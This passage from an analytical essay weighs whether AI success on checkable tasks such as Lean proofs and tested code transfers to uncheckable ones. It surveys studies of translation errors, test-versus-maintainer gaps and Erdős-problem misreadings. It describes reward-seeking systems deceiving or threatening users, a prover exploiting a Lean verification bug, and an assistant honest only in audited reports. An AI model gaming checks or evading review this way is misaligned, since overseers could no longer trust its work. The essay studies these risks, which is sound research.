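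The 50-unit limit in the pump example reflects a value judgement, because a lower limit would reduce the risk of an overdose but leave the resident in more pain. The specification also permits a pump that gives her nothing. ARIA's programme includes research on this problem. Ammann wants people with different interests to deliberate about acceptable risks, and the resulting specifications to be close to what the affected public would endorse on reflection. This reintroduces the difficulties of combining people's preferences and predicting what they would conclude after more thought.

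But people need to agree on much less to set a limit than to rank every possible life. Ann and Ben disagree about an afternoon walk, but they might still agree that nobody should tie a resident to a bed. A shield or verifier can enforce that rule without settling how either of them should spend the afternoon.

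## Whether success on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones

No optimality theorem covers the large neural networks that developers now train, because nobody has proved what goal, if any, such a network ends up pursuing. People rely on the network's record instead. That record is clearest on checkable tasks, such as writing proofs and computer programs, where somebody can score the results reliably and without much effort or expense. It is less clear what a good record on those tasks implies about work that nobody can score.

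### Easy values and hard values

Christiano's Arbital essay *Scalable AI control* defines the alignment problem as a gap between how well AI systems can contribute to human values and how well they can pursue other values. This gap could open if developers become especially good at building systems that pursue a reward signal or a short explicit formula. If human values fit neither form, the best systems might optimise simple proxies for what people want.

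The definition needs a common scale, since nobody knows how to compare a number of paperclips with the wellbeing of care-home residents. Christiano proposes comparing systems on subgoals that many values share. Money, knowledge and secure computers help with almost any goal, so one could compare how much money a system that serves the residents could earn with how much a paperclip maximiser built from the same technology could earn. Christiano thinks closing the gap for these subgoals alone would be pretty good news, because he thinks most catastrophes would come from AI systems failing to pursue them effectively on people's behalf.

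Many subgoals that different human values share are easy to check, which is a reason to expect success on checkable tasks to carry over to uncheckable ones. If AI systems reliably secured money and safety for people and left them in control, people could work out the harder values later. However, it is difficult to check whether a system is pursuing these subgoals on people's behalf. For example, a bank balance shows how much a system has earned, but not whether it will hand the money over when its owners ask.

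Wei Dai expects a system that serves complex human values to be more complex than one that makes paperclips, and therefore harder to design, code, maintain and secure. For example, a system that takes direction from a human controller gives attackers an extra target.

Another participant in the same discussion suggested a plan that postpones the hard questions. The AI system would put some people in a secure box with food and housing, acquire as much power as it can, and after 100 years ask them what to do next. Dai replied that rivals would try to send the people manipulative messages, and that it is hard to define "secure" in a way that accounts for a century of new technology. A defender of the plan answered that the box could block all messages, and that protecting it is no harder than protecting the AI's own hardware. Dai disagreed because an AI system, unlike a person, can copy itself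 and check the copies against one another, or move to hardware that is harder to attack.

Dai is probably right that human values add some difficulty, but none of this establishes how much. Christiano would be happy with a method that made advanced systems one per cent harder to deploy. The box does show that even a shared subgoal can depend on human values, since the system needs to know what counts as keeping people safe and in charge.

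Dai also thinks that people's reasoning tends to diverge when they have no easy way to check their ideas, as it has in politics and religion. If so, uncheckable tasks are hard for human overseers as well as the AI system.

### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Mathematics allows a fairly clean test of transfer, because a computer can check a proof but only a person can say which theorem they meant. Lean is a programming language for writing formal statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small trusted program, checks that a proof establishes a given formal statement. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel does not check whether this statement matches the intended problem.

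The blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so the statement is false because $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement but will never accept a proof of it.

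Trying to prove a formal translation of a theorem can expose a translation that is false, but not one that is too weak. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, which means that some point x satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every point y. Suppose a translator reverses the order of the quantifiers and writes that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x). This is trivially true, since x can be y itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof, but the proof would not show that f attains a maximum.

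The distinction became important in October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. According to Xena, about 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn did. That is weak evidence for Lean, since three papers chosen at random would all lack code about 17 per cent of the time.

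Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, noted that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the main results in these cases, so they are not failed translations. They would mislead only a reader who assumed that any paper with Lean code has had its main result checked.

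Reading a formal statement can also be a lot of work. One Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formally verified in 2026, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably make the formal statement false and therefore impossible to prove.

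### How often translations go wrong

Several groups have measured how often a formal statement that Lean accepts differs from what its source meant.

Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Lean*, used AI agents to convert 20 research papers on optimisation into Lean, including all the proofs. Four experts then compared the results with the papers, with two checking each paper. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, gave 227 statements from university textbooks to an agent built on GPT-5.2 to translate into Lean. Two language models judged the translations that Lean accepted, and three human reviewers examined every one that the models rejected. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' handwritten-style proofs one step at a time. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports on an earlier AI system that settled 44 conjectures about integer sequences, and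 people reviewed all the results.

| Source | Material | Translations that missed the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Definitions and theorems in 20 papers | 21 of 494 (4%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Textbook statements that Lean accepted | At least 54 of 198 (27%) |
| *The Faithfulness Gap* | Graduate-level analysis, pilot study | 19% |
| *LeanSide* | Correct steps in students' proofs | 18 of 1,038 (2%) |
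| *LeanSide* | Incorrect steps in students' proofs | 22 of 117 (19%) |
| *OEIS Open* | Conjectures that an AI system settled | 0 of 44 |

These figures are not directly comparable because the systems, material and standards differ. But they show that a checked proof leaves some questions open, and that translation can work.

The result for the 44 conjectures is more encouraging than the sample size suggests. With no errors in 44 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 7 per cent. But *OEIS Open* points out that a wrongly translated conjecture is likely to be easier to settle than a correctly translated one, so wrong translations should be over-represented among the solved cases. However, conjectures about integer sequences may be unusually easy to state in Lean.

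In Bai and colleagues' audit, the errors clustered in some papers. If each item had an independent 4 per cent chance of being wrong, only about seven of the 20 papers would have had no errors, but 13 had none. A small sample from one paper may therefore be a poor guide to another. Some of the risk came from the proving stage. When repeated attempts at a proof failed and the planning agent identified a missing assumption, the system could add that assumption to the theorem. This is legitimate if the paper relies on the assumption elsewhere, but in other cases it makes the theorem easier by changing what it claims. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) reports similar problems in textbook formalisations. In one case, the textbook states a theorem for matrices of any size n, but the Lean version consists of seven theorems for n = 1 to 7.

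The difference between the two rows for *LeanSide* is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use proofs as a safety check. Translation was about ten times less faithful for incorrect steps, which are the ones a checker most needs to catch. A typical student error was to leave out a transpose, so that the dimensions of two matrices didn't match. The translator was instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when the step was wrong, but Lean rejected such steps, and the translator kept revising them until Lean accepted them. These revisions silently corrected the student's mistakes, which made the translations less faithful.

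The benchmarks that researchers use to compare provers have defects of their own. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five benchmarks and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases a program could certify a defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem or assumptions that contradict each other. Some of these come from Lean's conventions, under which 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and 2 divided by 0 is 0. (The counts are not error rates, because the variants share many problems.)

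### Successes that solve a different problem

Even when few problems are misread, misreadings can make up a large share of the successes. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Google DeepMind's research agent on 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). The agent wrote its answers in ordinary prose rather than Lean, and mathematicians marked 200 of them as right or wrong. They judged 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the problem Erdős intended. The other 50 relied on a faulty or misinterpreted statement, which often made the problem trivial, and in one case the flaw was in Erdős's own paper.

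Suppose a system attempts 1,000 problems and misreads 100 of them. It solves half of the misread versions, because they are easy, and 1.5 per cent of the 900 it reads correctly. It then has 50 solutions to the wrong problem and about 14 to the right one, so 79 per cent of its successes are misreadings, roughly the proportion that Feng and colleagues found. The same selection effect makes an over-optimised reward model misleading. The effect would be weaker in a more capable system. If the system solved all the misread versions and half of the other 900 problems, misreadings would make up 18 per cent of its successes.

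People can also correct a misreading later. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how an AI system proved one version of a vaguely worded problem. Forum participants then worked out which version Erdős probably meant. One person involved asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could be extended to that version, and it could. Although the first proof answered a different question, it was useful because it gave people something definite to compare with their intentions. This is encouraging for goals that nobody can state properly in advance, but it depended on experts who could recognise the right problem when they saw it.

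### Code that passes its tests

Programmers usually check code with automated tests, which cover only part of what they want from it. METR, an evaluation organisation, compared such tests with a fuller review in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the project maintainers' own tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, give or take 19 points. Reviewers also looked for faults that would stop a maintainer from accepting the code, such as missing documentation, inadequate tests, or verbose code that was hard to maintain. METR concluded that test scores overestimate what such systems can do.

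In a larger comparison in March 2026, four active maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their software without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only about 68 per cent of them again. After adjusting for this inconsistency, the researchers found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, success rates were 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests.

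The gap may be widening. The researchers estimate that scores from the maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores on the tests, but with a standard error of 5.5 points this is only suggestive. When they compared only the best model at each date, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so there may be no real difference.

The same data also contain some evidence for transfer. The main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests do not measure. The AI systems had only one attempt at each task, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after comments from a maintainer. Tests can also wrongly reject good code. OpenAI points out that a test written for one particular change may reject a different solution that works just as well, though the maintainers found this problem in only one of 27 issues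 where they checked. All the models in the comparison date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the gap may be quite different now.

### Skill at proving and skill at translating

A more direct test of transfer is to give systems trained on a checkable task a related task that is harder to check. Zhang and colleagues' comparison comes close to this. Two of the systems, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover, specialise in writing Lean proofs. When Zhang and colleagues asked them only to translate statements, the judge models accepted 5 to 6 per cent of the results, compared with 20 to 27 per cent for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, general-purpose models that had a single attempt and no tools.

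Specialised skill at proving therefore did not carry over to translation here, partly because the provers often started writing a proof instead of following the instructions. That is still a failure of transfer, but a narrower one than misunderstanding the mathematics.

General-purpose models have since become much better at the same task. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the only judge. It accepted 83 per cent of translations from GPT-6 Astra and from Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21 per cent of its own. It rejected 54 of the newer models' translations that Lean had accepted, but closer review found translation errors in only four of them.

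That review deserves some caution because Claude Opus 5.5, one of the AI systems that carried it out, had produced some of the translations under review. Still, the reviewing method had agreed well with human reviewers on earlier cases. The old judge had also clearly made some mistakes, since it gave different grades to the two translations in nine pairs that Lean proved logically equivalent. A weaker judge can therefore underestimate a stronger system as well as miss its errors.

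Probably the best evidence for transfer in mathematics is that models that became much better at checkable problems also became much better at stating what somebody meant. This doesn't establish that one improvement caused the other, since the newer models may also have had more training text, better instruction training or direct practice at translation. To isolate the cause, developers would have to give one of two identical copies of a model extra training on checkable tasks, then have experts grade open-ended work from both without knowing which copy produced it.

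### What training on a check instils

Better performance on open-ended tasks would still not show what a system is trying to do. If developers train the care-home assistant on medical questions with known answers, it may learn to give either true answers or whatever answers the grader will accept. The same ambiguity exists between the direct translator and the human simulator.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour during training but different behaviour elsewhere. In one form, called reward-seeking, the system learns to pursue the reward itself or the grader's approval.

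Christiano describes a simple version in which the user has a button that gives the system a reward. He thinks this would work well for weak systems and get worse as they improve. A system that plans parties at a world-class level would produce the plan that looks best to the user rather than the best one, and an even more capable system might deceive or threaten the user to get the button pressed. Training favours behaviour that earned reward in the past, and several goals could produce that behaviour, including the intended one. Christiano's statement that all such a learner "really cares about is the reward signal" is therefore too strong as a claim about every trained network.

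Developers could avoid the button by training a system to imitate people. Christiano objects that this limits the system to human performance, sometimes for silly reasons. For example, a car that copies human drivers will wait a few hundred milliseconds before braking when the brake lights ahead come on.

A bug in Lean is a real example of the risk from imperfect graders. In versions before 4.20.0, the command "apply?" could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had properly verified. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. They conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Three cases are too few to support a claim about "any" loophole, and the prover may have repeated a command that had worked before, without aiming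 to deceive the checker. But the example does show that the safety of a formal objective depends on the program that scores it.

Feedback from a checker can also distort results without changing what a system has learned. Zhang and colleagues switched the tools of their GPT-5.2 agent on and off in every combination. Feedback from Lean produced most of the increase in the number of statements that Lean accepted, but nearly half of the extra statements failed the test of meaning. The agent's network stayed the same throughout, so these failures did not come from a learned goal. The agent kept revising until the check passed, as the translator in *LeanSide* did. The rest of the extra statements passed both tests, so removing the feedback would have made the agent worse by both standards.

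### Finding a wrong goal

A wrong goal does less damage if people notice it early, which is much easier when they can check outcomes. Suppose a system goes wrong on a fraction q of its tasks, and a reviewer who examines such a task recognises the fault with probability d. If the reviewer examines n tasks at random, the chance of catching at least one fault is

$$1-(1-dq)^n$$

With q = 0.01, this gives:

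| Chance of recognising a fault (d) | Chance of catching one in 300 reviews | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 300 |
| 50% | 78% | 600 |
| 5% | 14% | 6,000 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

The chance that a check catches a fault, d, is close to 100 per cent for a proof of a precisely stated theorem. It is lower for a translated statement, but experts can raise it by taking more time. If the assistant writes reassuring reports about residents who never complain, d may be close to zero for the faults that matter, and checking more reports won't help.

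Some questions that seem uncheckable could be checked slowly. Jessica Taylor, in her account of Christiano's views, notes that a person could spend a day examining a decision that took the system a second, as long as only a small fraction of decisions are checked this way. For example, a care home could pay an independent geriatrician to spend a day with one resident in a hundred, chosen at random after the assistant has written its report.

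This argument depends on random selection. If the assistant can tell which reports the geriatrician will check, it could be honest in those and misleading in the others, and 300 clean reviews would be no evidence about the rest. Taylor similarly reports that statistical learning can offer good guarantees when a system meets the same kinds of cases in use as in training. If somebody could reliably tell training cases from those met in use, the training data alone cannot show whether a system will generalise well. Tasks that nobody can check always differ from checked ones in at least that respect, although a system might not be able to detect the difference.

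The same limit applies to the experiments. Expert reviewers could eventually decide whether a Lean statement matched a paper, or whether code was good enough to merge. These studies therefore measure transfer from tasks that are quick to check to tasks that are slow to check, and nobody can measure transfer to a task whose result will never be known.

People make progress on questions with no quick feedback. For example, Taylor notes that scientists can make predictions about distant galaxies using rules of reasoning they learned on more familiar problems. She takes this as a sign that simple rules of reasoning can generalise to such questions, and the improvement of general-purpose models at translating mathematics fits that view. This evidence is better evidence about ability than about goals. An assistant could learn to judge accurately whether a resident is lonely and still report that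 she is content if its training rewarded that report.
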